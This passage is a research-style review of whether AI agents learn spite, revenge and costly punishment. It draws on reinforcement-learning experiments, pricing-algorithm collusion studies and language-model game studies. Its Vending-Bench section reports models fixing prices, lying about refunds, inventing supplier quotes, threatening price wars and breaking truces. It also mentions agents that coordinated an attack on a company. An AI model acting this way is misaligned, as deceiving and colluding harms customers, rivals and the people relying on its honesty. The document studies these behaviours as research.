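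Macé and colleagues, who propose making AI systems less spiteful, give another reason for doubt. A less spiteful AI might get worse deals from its competitors, but they expect this effect to be small because other agents may know little about its preferences or may have already made their own commitments. If opponents in training are just as unresponsive to an AI's preferences, spite would be of little use there as a commitment device.

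### Harm that raises the score

Spite can also pay when nobody changes their behaviour in response. Suppose N agents work on the same task, and the developer rewards each for its lead over the average of the others. An agent can pay k to cost one of its N − 1 rivals d. Its own result falls by k and the rivals' average falls by d/(N − 1), so its lead changes by

d/(N − 1) − k.

With k = 1 and d = 3, the lead grows by 0.5 among three agents and shrinks by 0.7 among eleven. Harm increases the lead only if N is less than 1 + d/k, which is four in this example. The formula has no term for what the target did earlier, so attacking a helpful colleague raises the score as much as attacking a cheat. Relative scoring therefore favours general spite more directly than retribution.

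Large groups offer less protection against spite if the developer keeps only the top scorer. An agent that trails the leader by 1.5 points can give up 1 point to take 3 away from the leader. This puts the agent 0.5 points ahead of the former leader, whether the group has three members or eleven. In a large group, though, a third agent is more likely to be close behind, and it would benefit from the attack without giving up any points.

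An agent that attacks whoever is ahead can seem to be punishing unfair behaviour. In a public goods game, a free rider finishes ahead of the contributors, so such an agent will often attack the free rider. To tell this apart from retribution, an experimenter could let one player get ahead by luck and another by cheating, and compare how heavily the agent attacks each.

Relative scoring could produce spite even in a system that learned its objective perfectly. A system that wants to maximise its lead over the average score of two rivals wants each rival to lose points, and values each point a rival loses as much as half a point of its own. A network might instead learn to value only its own score, or to value winning and treat harming rivals as one of several ways to win. Training scores alone may not show which of these motives a network has learned.

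Rewarding agents for outscoring each other gives them no reason to do harm if they cannot affect each other. Group relative policy optimisation, a common way to train language models, has a model attempt the same problem several times and rewards the attempts that score above the group's average. If the attempts run separately, none can lower another's score. But agents scored only on their own results may still have a reason to harm each other. If two agents sell to the same customers, one may earn more by ruining the other.

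Training schemes may also reward each member of a team of agents according to how much it seems to have contributed. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson expects this to lead to free-riding, deceptive claims of credit and agents that hide their work so that others cannot take credit for it. He also warns that competitive training, such as telling agents to go and make money, could lead to conflict and attempts to gain power over other agents. These are predictions about where training is heading, since the public information he had seen covered only the training of subagents, which take their tasks from another agent.

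### Revenge copied from people

Human behaviour is a more direct source of retribution than relative scoring or Chicken, neither of which requires a wrongdoer. People often punish those who have wronged them even when it brings no benefit. Macé and colleagues consider a system trained to imitate such people. An objective that includes revenge would predict their actions better than one that includes only their material interests. A reward model, a network that learns from human judgements which behaviour to reward, could likewise come to reward revenge.

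A system that imitates people may infer the wrong motive from their behaviour. Someone who punishes a supplier to prevent further cheating does much the same thing as someone who wants the supplier to suffer, and the two are hard to tell apart if the training examples rarely include cases where punishment could not deter. A system may also learn people's mistakes. Macé and colleagues cite research showing that human negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss. A system that learned to do the same might fight over gains it could have shared.

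Nearly all language models learn from human text, which includes examples of revenge. However, it also includes examples of forgiveness and mediation, and training a model to predict what a vengeful person would say does not by itself make it vengeful. Later stages of training affect which of these patterns the model follows in its own actions. If the people who rate its answers disapprove of needless retaliation, those stages should make revenge less likely.

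The copying route would be easier to test than the others. A developer could train two models on the same multi-agent tasks but remove needless retaliation from the human examples used to train one of them. If both models then retaliated equally, those examples would not be the cause.

Future models may also learn from the records of earlier agents. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face, and Anderson thinks accounts of this will almost certainly enter training data. He doesn't expect one incident to have a large effect, but suggests that repeated incidents could reinforce the tendency to form such groups. Accounts of agents sabotaging their rivals could teach models to retaliate in the same way.

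### Threats that training never triggers

If a threat always deters defection, selection does not act on how severe the threat is, as with grim trigger. Suppose one agent would respond to a defection by refusing the partner's next request, and another would delete all of the partner's work. If no partner ever defects, reinforcement learning has no examples from which to correct the harsher agent. How that agent would respond to a defection depends on what its network has learned in other situations.

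A few defections may not be enough to change this. Suppose the harsher response lowers the punisher's score by an extra 20 points, but a partner defects in only one training episode in 10,000. The average loss is then 0.002 points per episode. If scores vary by about 5 points between episodes, a developer comparing the two agents' average scores would need millions of episodes to see the difference. If the extra severity harms only the target, it does not lower the punisher's score, and under relative scoring it may raise the punisher's standing.

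Real training is usually less orderly than this because learners try random moves, especially early on, so partners do defect and agents do carry out their threats. During that period, punishments that greatly reduce the punisher's own reward should become less common. Severe punishment can persist if it barely reduces the punisher's reward, or if the random moves stop before the agent has learned restraint. Developers could check for this by staging defections and observing how the agent responds.

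The missing triggers may appear in deployment, where a message may get lost or another company's agent may have conflicting instructions or a bug. An agent that learned to treat missing work as a defection could respond to a network failure by permanently locking its supplier's account. If the supplier's agent had the same training, it might respond just as harshly, and together they could do far more damage than the original failure did. Macé and colleagues see human vengeance as a possible precedent. Deterrence may explain why people take revenge, but some belief systems have included eternal torment for sinners, which is far more than deterrence among neighbours requires.

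Punishment may also generalise badly when agents carry it out often. Suppose that punishing a defector lowers the punisher's reward by 1, and that a defector that reforms raises it by 4. If 90% of defectors reform when punished, an agent that punishes all of them gets an average reward of 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 per defector. An agent that can pick out those who will reform, and punishes only them, gets 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 2.7. The difference is so small that a network may never learn to tell them apart from the rest. If only half reform, the averages are 1 and 1.5, a large enough difference to make the distinction worth learning.

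Macé and colleagues suggest that networks might learn a desire to punish because it is simpler than working out each time whether punishment will help. In the example, this would be less likely if training included many defectors that never reform, because punishing them would lower the network's reward. It would also be less likely if the network already predicted other agents well, because it could then tell when punishment would help without learning anything new.

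### Whether a habit becomes a lasting goal

All four routes assume that training can give a system a lasting goal about other agents. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents generally try to preserve them, so preferences may outlast other habits.

On one account of training, a system picks up rough motives early, and these later develop into a more coherent goal. Once the system understands that it is being trained, it behaves well to protect that goal. A few competitive games early in training could then matter more than many later corrections. On the other account, early experience has no lasting effect, and the result depends only on the training objective and on which solutions networks find most easily. In that case, removing relative scoring could still help, but changing the order of the tasks would not.

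Researchers could find evidence against both accounts. Macé and colleagues would doubt their approach if networks trained for a long time among other agents never formed motives about whether those agents' preferences were satisfied, or if such motives formed but were unrelated to the system's final goals. They think such motives are more likely to form when other agents' preferences are easy to observe.

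### What Claude did in a simulated market

Some evidence on competitive training comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. In a related test, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can trade and message each other. Customers nearly always buy the cheapest product, so a model can lose sales whenever a rival undercuts it.

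Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 traces some of this to training. Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, and it left that training out of Opus 4.8.

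Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but made much less money. With both models at their highest reasoning effort and a starting balance of $500, Opus 4.8 finished the solo test with $2,992 and Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. These losses seem to explain only part of the gap, since Opus 4.8 reached $5,787 at a lower effort setting, where it had to condense its memory less often.

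After Anthropic removed the training, Andon Labs no longer found deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8. The model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and frequently threatened price wars against agents that broke the agreement. Anderson therefore overstates the change in writing that the lies, cartels, threats and refused refunds disappeared. The comparison was also not a controlled experiment, as the two models may have differed in other ways. Anthropic does not describe how it scored the removed training, so the comparison cannot show whether relative scoring caused the behaviour.

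Later Claude models did not follow a steady trend. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 returned to deceptive negotiation and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers two more models. The table compares price-fixing with each model's earnings in the solo test.

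| Claude model | Price-fixing | Solo balance |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | Yes, but less often | $2,992 |
| Opus 5 | In all six Arena games | $11,182 |
| Opus 5.5 | None; considered and rejected it about thirty times | $9,235 |

Selecting models for profit need not select for misconduct such as price fixing, although the two models with the highest balances here were also more willing to fix prices. GPT-6 Astra finished the solo test with $15,515, more than any of these models, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. Opus 5.5 made three times as much as Opus 4.8 without joining a cartel, but it did lie to suppliers.

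### Profit or revenge?

The cartels are weak evidence of spite, because a cartel raises the profits of all its members. An agent that cares about its own balance has an obvious reason to join, but an agent that wants its rivals to do badly has less reason. If agents were scored only relative to one another, a cartel that benefited every member equally would be worth nothing to any of them.

The price-war threats are closer to retaliation because they targeted agents that had broken an agreement. In one, Opus 4.8 warned a competitor that the competitor would run out of money first, then wrote, "Please restore your benchmark prices and I'll keep holding mine right there." The threat came with an offer to stop, and carrying it out would also have cost Opus 4.8 money. This fits deterrence in a repeated game, though the agreement benefited the sellers at their customers' expense.

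Much of the other misconduct had nothing to do with a perceived wrong. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 invented competing quotes to get lower prices from suppliers and paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games. It also broke 11 truces, while a GPT model broke two and a Kimi model broke one. Profit-seeking is a simpler explanation for all of this, although an agent that valued punishing broken agreements might still break its own.

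Even when Opus 4.8 declined to collude, its restraint was partly calculated, since it tended to mention the risk of punishment in its reasoning. An earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, had appealed to ethics instead. Opus 4.8 also often recognised that it was in a simulation, so it may have treated both its threats and its victims as part of a game.

Profit-seeking alone could explain these examples, but they do not rule out a vengeful motive. Researchers could test for one by having a rival break the cartel just before the end of the simulated year, when a price war could no longer deter anyone and would only reduce the agent's own balance.

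## Do reinforcement-learning agents learn to punish one another?

Reinforcement learners should learn to punish if punishing increases their total reward over time. This is difficult to learn because punishing immediately reduces the punisher's reward, while the benefit comes later and only if another learner changes its behaviour.

Suppose agent B gains 2 points of reward by defecting on agent A, and A loses 4. A can then give up 1 point to take 3 from B. If A punished every defection, B would have a net loss of 1 each time and would eventually stop defecting. Suppose also that each punishment makes B one percentage point less likely to defect in each of the next 100 rounds. This saves A an average of 0.04 points per round, or 4 in total, which is four times what A gave up.

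An ordinary reinforcement learner is unlikely to discover this, because it treats other agents as part of its environment. A saves the 0.04 in each later round whether or not it fines B again, so the saving raises its value estimates for fining and not fining equally, while the cost of 1 lowers only the estimate for fining. A therefore stops fining except when it tries a random move. If A fines 5% of defections, B gains 2 from each defection and loses an average of 0.15 to fines, so B learns to defect every time.

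The problem is smaller when the other agent reacts immediately, because the learner can connect the reaction to its own action. In Morris and colleagues' simulations, victims overcame the problem because they inherited a tendency to find punishing rewarding.

### Giving learners the means to punish

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared several learning methods in four small grid-world games. In one of them, the Coin Game, two agents collect coloured coins. An agent gains 1 point for each coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Each agent could also give up 1.1 points to fine the other 1.1 points, slightly more than an agent gains by taking a coin.

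Ordinary independent learners never learned to use the fines effectively and went on taking each other's coins. They failed to cooperate in the other three games too. However, the fines were unfavourable to punishers, who lost as much as their targets. In the experiments with people described earlier, the target usually lost three times as much as the punisher.

A method called LOLA takes into account how an agent's actions will change what the other agent learns, which ordinary learners ignore. It did better than independent learning in the Coin Game and in a game about clearing snow, but not in two other games. LOLA may have encouraged cooperation through its ordinary moves, so these results are not clear evidence that it learned to punish.

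Other methods give agents an extra reward for punishing. In the Coin Game, two agents trained with one such method ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins, because punishing had come to earn them more reward than the task itself.

Tang and colleagues' own method, APC, uses a formula to determine punishment instead of having agents learn when to punish by trial and error. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. The formula then sets heavier fines for more harmful actions and makes fines less frequent if earlier ones have not reduced defection. Groups using APC earned the most in all four games. When opponents never reformed, APC agents gradually stopped punishing them, as agents that punish only to deter should.

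APC agents do not choose whether to bear the cost of punishing. In Tang and colleagues' analysis of the public goods game, this cost does not affect whether an agent contributes, because the agent bears it either way. The results show that reliable punishers can teach others to cooperate, but not that learners would become reliable punishers on their own. APC also counts an action as defection if it is especially harmful to the punisher, so an APC agent might fine an honest competitor.

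### A bounty for punishing defectors

In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) let agents learn whether to punish. In each population, five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. Each agent used up to three small neural networks, one to choose a partner, one to play the game and one to decide whether to punish. The experimenters ran each version twenty times.

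After each round, agents could use direct punishment, third-party punishment, or both. In direct punishment, each of the two players decided whether to punish the other. In third-party punishment, two randomly chosen outsiders each judged one of the players. In some versions, agents also chose their partner for each episode based on everyone's public reputation. An agent's reputation rose by 1 when it cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector. It fell by 1 when it defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator.

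An agent lost 10 points when it punished another, and the target lost 3. The punisher received a bounty if the target was a defector and nothing if it was a cooperator. With a bounty of 7, punishing a defector still lost the punisher 3 points. No population learned to punish under these terms, and all of them ended in defection, even when punishing would have improved an agent's reputation and made it a more attractive partner. With a bounty of 12, punishing a defector gained the punisher 2 points, and every population learned to cooperate.

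The table compares the populations with the larger bounty at the end of training.

| Who could punish | Cooperation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Lowest | Second highest |
| Partners, with partner selection | Slightly higher | Highest |
| Outsiders, with or without partner selection | Higher | Intermediate |
| Partners and outsiders, with or without partner selection | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest |

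The populations that cooperated most earned least because they kept punishing cooperators. Including the bounty, punishing a defector lowers the combined score of the two agents by 1 point, while punishing a cooperator lowers it by 13. In the populations with only direct punishment, agents often punished cooperators at first, but defection remained common until about episode 350, so they had many chances to learn whom to punish. Once they had learned, cooperation rose quickly and punishment became rarer than in any other population.

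Cooperation rose much earlier with third-party punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that it rose too quickly for every agent to see enough defectors, so some never learned to avoid punishing cooperators. Allowing both kinds of punishment doubled the opportunities to punish cooperators by mistake.

Partner selection helped direct punishment by giving more games to cooperators and to agents that punished justly. It also smoothed out small cycles in which punishment declined and defection returned, though it slightly slowed learning with third-party punishment. When agents could see reputations while deciding whether to punish, defection took over. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that punishment works better as a response to the target's latest action than to its whole record.

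The environment helped these populations by deciding which punishments were just, keeping accurate reputations and providing the bounties. Agents that punish for a bounty also have no incentive to reform the target, and they lose future bounties if it does reform.

### Why pointless rules can help

Dasgupta and Musolesi took the idea of a bounty from *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020), an experiment in which agents learned to enforce taboos. The agents foraged for berries, some of which were poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents had trouble learning which berry had harmed them. When other agents punished an agent that ate a poisonous berry, the punishment came at once and was easier to connect to the berry.

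The experimenters then added a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents learned to punish violations and obey the taboos faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of training. The extra taboo gives them more practice at punishing. If, for example, agents eat a poisonous berry in 1 of every 100 meals and the forbidden harmless one in 9, a learner sees ten violations instead of one. The added practice helps it enforce the useful rule as long as it treats both kinds of violator alike.

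*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) gives another reason why pointless rules might help. Members of a group may not know how many others are willing to punish, and they can find out with little at stake by watching what happens when somebody breaks a trivial rule. In the paper's simulations, groups with many undemanding "silly rules" were less likely to collapse after a false alarm about the number of punishers. Boyd and Richerson had shown that punishment can sustain a useless rule, and these results suggest that the rule can sustain punishment in turn.

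Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that the berries in Köster and colleagues' experiment grew back abundantly, so agents did not have to choose between their own interest and the group's. Every group also had twelve members. The experiment shows how agents can learn to enforce a rule when the environment supports enforcement, but does not solve the second-order free-rider problem.

Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues studied agents that had to work out what their group disapproved of. The agents saw all the sanctions in the group, learned to predict which behaviour would be sanctioned, and received an extra reward for sanctioning in line with that prediction. Tang and colleagues later found that rewards of this kind can go wrong. The agents that punished everything in the Coin Game used a similar norm-based method.

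### When some agents follow the majority

Imitation may help to sustain punishment when punishers get no reward for it. In *The complementary roles of conformity and Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed agents on a grid, where each played with its neighbours as a cooperator, a defector or a punisher. Two cooperators got 1 each, and a defector got b from a cooperator. Punishers also cooperated, but gave up 0.1 to fine each neighbouring defector 0.5.

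When b is 1.3, a defector gets 1.3 from a cooperator but only 0.8 from a punisher, while a cooperator gets 1 from either. Defecting therefore gives a higher payoff than cooperating unless punishers make up at least 60% of the neighbours that cooperate.

Some agents used Q-learning, and the rest were conformists that tended to copy the majority of their neighbours. In a population of Q-learners alone, punishers almost died out early on. After defection had spread, some cooperators became punishers, but too few to reverse it. Cooperation did best when conformists made up about 40% of the population. Cooperators outnumbered defectors up to a b of about 1.6, compared with 1.2 without conformists. Cooperation was lowest when conformists made up 80%.

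Fan and colleagues attribute this to where the agents ended up on the grid. When 40% of the agents were conformists, the conformists formed the centres of cooperative clusters, and Q-learners at the edges punished defectors and helped the clusters expand. At 80%, many punishers were surrounded by other punishers and had no defectors within reach. Conformists also ignore payoffs, so a fine does not deter them directly. The pattern was similar on a network with some long-distance links but weaker on one where a few agents had very many neighbours.

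Some Q-learners here kept punishing without a bounty, unlike those in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment, but punishing reduced their own reward very little. They also had less to learn, because a punisher automatically fined every neighbouring defector and could not fine a cooperator, and each learner observed only its own current strategy. A learner could find out whether being a punisher increased its reward, but it could not learn to retaliate against a particular neighbour.

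### Did pricing algorithms learn to punish?

The best-known claim that learners discovered punishment on their own comes from a 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. Two Q-learning programs sold competing products, and each chose from 15 prices based only on what both had charged in the previous period. They learned to charge well above the competitive level. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price for a single period, its rival cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to reward high prices and punish price cuts.

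Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, tested them with learning switched off, and found the same pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, so the programs did deter the simplest kind of cheating.

In other tests, however, the experimenters forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which leaves its rival better off. The rival responded by cutting its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In about nine pairs out of ten, the programs returned to the same pattern of prices from every possible starting point, so they would have gone back to high prices after any disturbance.

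A strategy that punishes any departure from the agreed price, even an increase, could still deter cheating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore calculated the most profitable way for a program to depart from the usual prices, given how the other program would react. Departing this way raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average. They also trained five more pairs until the programs' behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, and the gain was still 10.4%. A real competitor could not make this calculation without knowing its rival's entire strategy, but the result shows that the high prices survived partly because neither program had tried the most profitable deviation. Both made fewer random moves as training went on, so they stopped gathering the experience they needed to find it.

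The programs also failed to keep prices high with new opponents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on a scale from 0, the competitive level, to 1, the monopoly level. Programs that had trained together reached 0.67, but those paired with unfamiliar programs reached only 0.13. When the opponent was a grim-trigger program that began by cooperating, 77% of the programs undercut it within four periods and set off its permanent punishment. Training did not produce a proper punishment rule, although the programs could have represented one. The experimenters wrote two such rules by hand in the same format.

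Newer learning methods may do better. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used neural networks that could set any price within a range and learned from batches of experience. They could reach collusive prices within about 50,000 periods, compared with about a million in the earlier experiment. In 36% of simulations, learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable. The older programs also deterred such deviations, and the figure does not show whether a cleverer deviation would be profitable.

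*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gives a clearer example, from a simpler market, of an algorithm learning to retaliate and then forgive. The Q-learning algorithm learned to charge the monopoly price if both firms had done so in the previous round. If the competitor deviated, it charged the competitive price for one round and then offered to cooperate again.

An AI agent that locks out a colleague after an act of sabotage may do the same after any unexpected change. An experimenter could check by having the colleague do something unexpected but helpful.

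### A policy of punishing or a motive to punish

Most of these experiments fix the agents' motives, or what they value, in advance. They study only which policies the agents learn for acting in each situation, including policies that punish.

Dasgupta and Musolesi say that their bounty could represent either an outside payment or an internal reward. The difference does not affect learning, but it would affect selection. An agent that punishes a defector loses 10 points and receives a bounty of 12, so it ends up 2 points better off if the bounty is an outside payment, but 10 points worse off if the bounty represents satisfaction. In the second case, a developer choosing agents by their real results would reject those that enjoy punishing, unless they gain enough from the cooperation they create to make up for the lost points. The experiment does not test this, because every agent in a population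 has the same bounty and none is replaced.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, mixed agents with different motives in populations of 16. The agents chose partners and played a prisoner's dilemma. One type learned only from its own payoff. The other eight types learned from an internal reward, for example for raising the pair's total payoff, for lowering it, or for always defecting. Half of each population had the same motive, and the other half contained one agent of each remaining type.

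A motive that sounds cooperative could backfire. One type of agent followed a norm against defecting on anyone who had cooperated in the previous game, and lost 5 points of internal reward each time it broke the norm. Because agents sometimes moved at random, the safest way to avoid this loss was to play with defectors, against whom it could not break the norm. These agents learned to seek out hostile partners and still cooperated with them. The hostile partners exploited them and went unpunished.

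None of the nine types was retributive. A retributive agent would receive an internal reward for defecting on partners that had defected before. It too would have a reason to seek out defectors, but it would leave each of them with 1 point instead of the 4 they get from exploiting a cooperator. It would also earn only 1 point, compared with the 3 it could earn by cooperating with a cooperative partner. Selection by game payoff would therefore work against it unless enough defectors began cooperating.

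These experiments provide little evidence about whether a learned policy of punishing can turn into a motive. Many of the agents were lookup tables or small networks trained on a single game, and such agents can keep punishing out of habit without valuing the harm. To test more capable agents for a motive, an experimenter could let an agent learn one way to punish defectors, then replace that option with an unfamiliar way to harm them that brings no reward. The agent would have a reason to use the new option only if it had come to value harming defectors.

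## Do language-model agents retaliate in games, and does the habit spread?

Language models start a game with habits from their training. Many recent models stop cooperating with a partner that defects, which usually also raises their own payoff. When experimenters have given models the option of costly punishment, the models have used it erratically and often punished agents that had done nothing wrong.

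### Paying to punish

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had groups of four agents play the public goods game from the 16-city study of human punishment. Each agent received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. In some groups, agents could then anonymously punish another member, giving up tokens to remove three times as many from that member. All the agents in a group ran on the same Qwen 2.5 model, in one of six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

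In the human experiments Teo uses for comparison, contributions in the last round averaged 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it. The table gives the models' results. The targeting slope is the extra punishment a member received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive slope means agents punished more generous members more heavily. The last column is the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

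| Parameters | Last contribution, no punishment | Last contribution, with punishment | Targeting slope | Retaliation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

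Punishment did not raise contributions at any model size. Three of the models punished generous members more, while the largest punished low contributors more. Some people punish generous members in revenge for earlier fines, but Teo doubts that the models did so, because two of the three targeted generous members in the first round, before anyone could have fined them. That reasoning does not apply to the third, the 7-billion-parameter model, which punished low contributors in the first round and targeted generous ones only later. Teo also warns that the relationship between contributions and punishment varies a lot with the wording of the prompt.

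The near-zero correlations suggest that the agents did not retaliate, but the punishment prompts that Teo prints list each member's contribution in the current round and do not mention earlier fines. Even a vengeful agent would probably have shown no correlation. The printed prompts for the contribution decision show an agent its past earnings but do not list its fines separately, which may also explain why the agents learned so little from fines.

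Teo then changed only the name of the sanction, calling it a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points. "Punishment", the harshest word, did not discourage contributions, and it produced the highest final contributions at three of the four model sizes tested. Teo concludes that the sanction's economic cost, not the connotations of its name, lowers contributions. But the name clearly had some effect. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 tokens in the last round when the prompt called the sanction punishment, and 5.9 when it called it points. This difference is larger than the effect of adding punishment at any size in the table.

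Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with small open-weight models. The option of costly punishment raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

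Median spending on punishment in these groups was 2.5 points per agent per round, which took another 7.5 points from the targets. At that rate, a group of four lost 40 points each round. The same group would gain only 48 points if its members went from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

In both experiments, however, punishment had less room to raise contributions than it does among people, whose contributions tend to collapse without it. Even without punishment, eight of the eleven models with complete results in Bin Tareaf's game still contributed more than three quarters of their endowment in the last round.

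Rejecting an unfair offer is another way to give up points to punish someone. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. A responder who turns down 20 points therefore deprives the proposer of 80. Bin Tareaf gave models a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, while Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 rejected nearly all of them. The rejected offers included equal splits, so the high rejection rates are not clear evidence of a strong urge to punish unfairness.

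### Fear of a cycle

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a public goods game with punishment, using prompts that included a history of earlier punishments. One agent running on Mixtral punished no one in the first round. Its stated reasoning was that punishing "may initiate a cycle of retaliation" and that it was better to watch for a clear pattern of free riding first.

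This is a single quoted decision, and Madmoun and Lahlou do not say how often agents reasoned this way. The idea may also have come from the experiment. The agent had already played other games, and Claude Opus 4.1 had written lessons from them that were added to the agent's prompt. The instructions for writing these lessons included a sample warning that indiscriminate punishment creates destructive cycles.

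One agent, running on DeepSeek, punished the lowest contributor, which had given 10 tokens when others gave 12 to 15, and justified this with a lesson about immediate punishment. Another, running on Qwen, noted in the last round that the others had fined it heavily even though it had contributed about as much as they had. It then contributed nothing, which an observer could easily have mistaken for revenge, but the reason it gave was that the game was ending.

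Madmoun and Lahlou also let agents send each other a one-word message before contributing. When the game multiplied contributions by 1.6, average contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the endowment, but average payoffs fell by 31%. Every contribution increases the group's total payoff, so the loss presumably came from heavier punishment. When the multiplier was 4, messages increased both contributions and payoffs.

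### Answering defection with defection

Retaliation is easier to see in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player knows what its partner has just done. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elif Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after a single negative interaction, much as a grim trigger player would. Although Akata's study was published in 2025, the result is an early one, from much older models.

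*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. The table shows how often some of them cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, depending on their partner's previous move.

| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
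| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first four models nearly always answered defection with defection. GPT-5 Nano hardly retaliated, because it defected regardless of what its partner did. Llama 3.3 cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation, which gave partners a reason to defect.

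Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and compares them to grim trigger. But a strict tit-for-tat player would also never cooperate immediately after its partner defects. The two strategies differ only once the partner cooperates again, when tit-for-tat forgives and grim trigger does not. The figures also combine all opponents, including programs that always defect, which an agent has no reason to forgive.

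If these rates held against every partner, accidents could easily start feuds. Suppose one of two Claude Opus 4.6 agents defected by mistake. Each defection would provoke another with a probability of 95.5%, so the chance of at least five retaliations in a row, enough to take up half of a ten-round game, would be about 79%.

Even a model that always retaliated in this way might not be motivated by revenge. Defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round, so a purely self-interested model would also defect. The two motives lead to different moves when punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, but Teo and Bin Tareaf tested punishment on smaller models than most of those in the table. Differences between the models may therefore partly explain why the results differ between the two kinds of game.

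Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, even though its partner could no longer respond. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, the last. Defecting in the last round against a partner that has always cooperated is exploitation, not retaliation. Opus 4.6 would be the more interesting model to study further because it often passes up the gain from a last-round defection. If it defected in the last round mostly against partners that had defected earlier, it would be retaliating when deterrence no longer mattered. Affonso reports only the average last-round rate, which doesn't show whether this happened.

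Some smaller models retaliate too little to protect themselves. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) paired open-weight models with extortionate and generous opponents for 30 rounds. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often did not retaliate, which left them open to exploitation. Models trained to reason at length tended to pursue immediate gains, which undermined long-term cooperation. Several of these reasoning models reciprocated more when briefly reminded to maximise the total payoff over all rounds, so they had failed to reciprocate partly because they gave too little weight to later rounds.

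Agents also need to recognise a wrong before they can retaliate. Shi and colleagues had agents announce their moves before making them. In one game, five diners share a bill, and each is tempted to order an expensive meal because the others will pay most of the extra cost. Agents running on Llama 4 Maverick went against 98% of their announcements, but usually by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. An agent that retaliated against every broken promise would mostly have punished them for cooperating. When the experimenters mixed models, some treated announcements as commitments and others did not, and the resulting differences in payoff lasted all ten rounds.

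### Which habits would selection favour?

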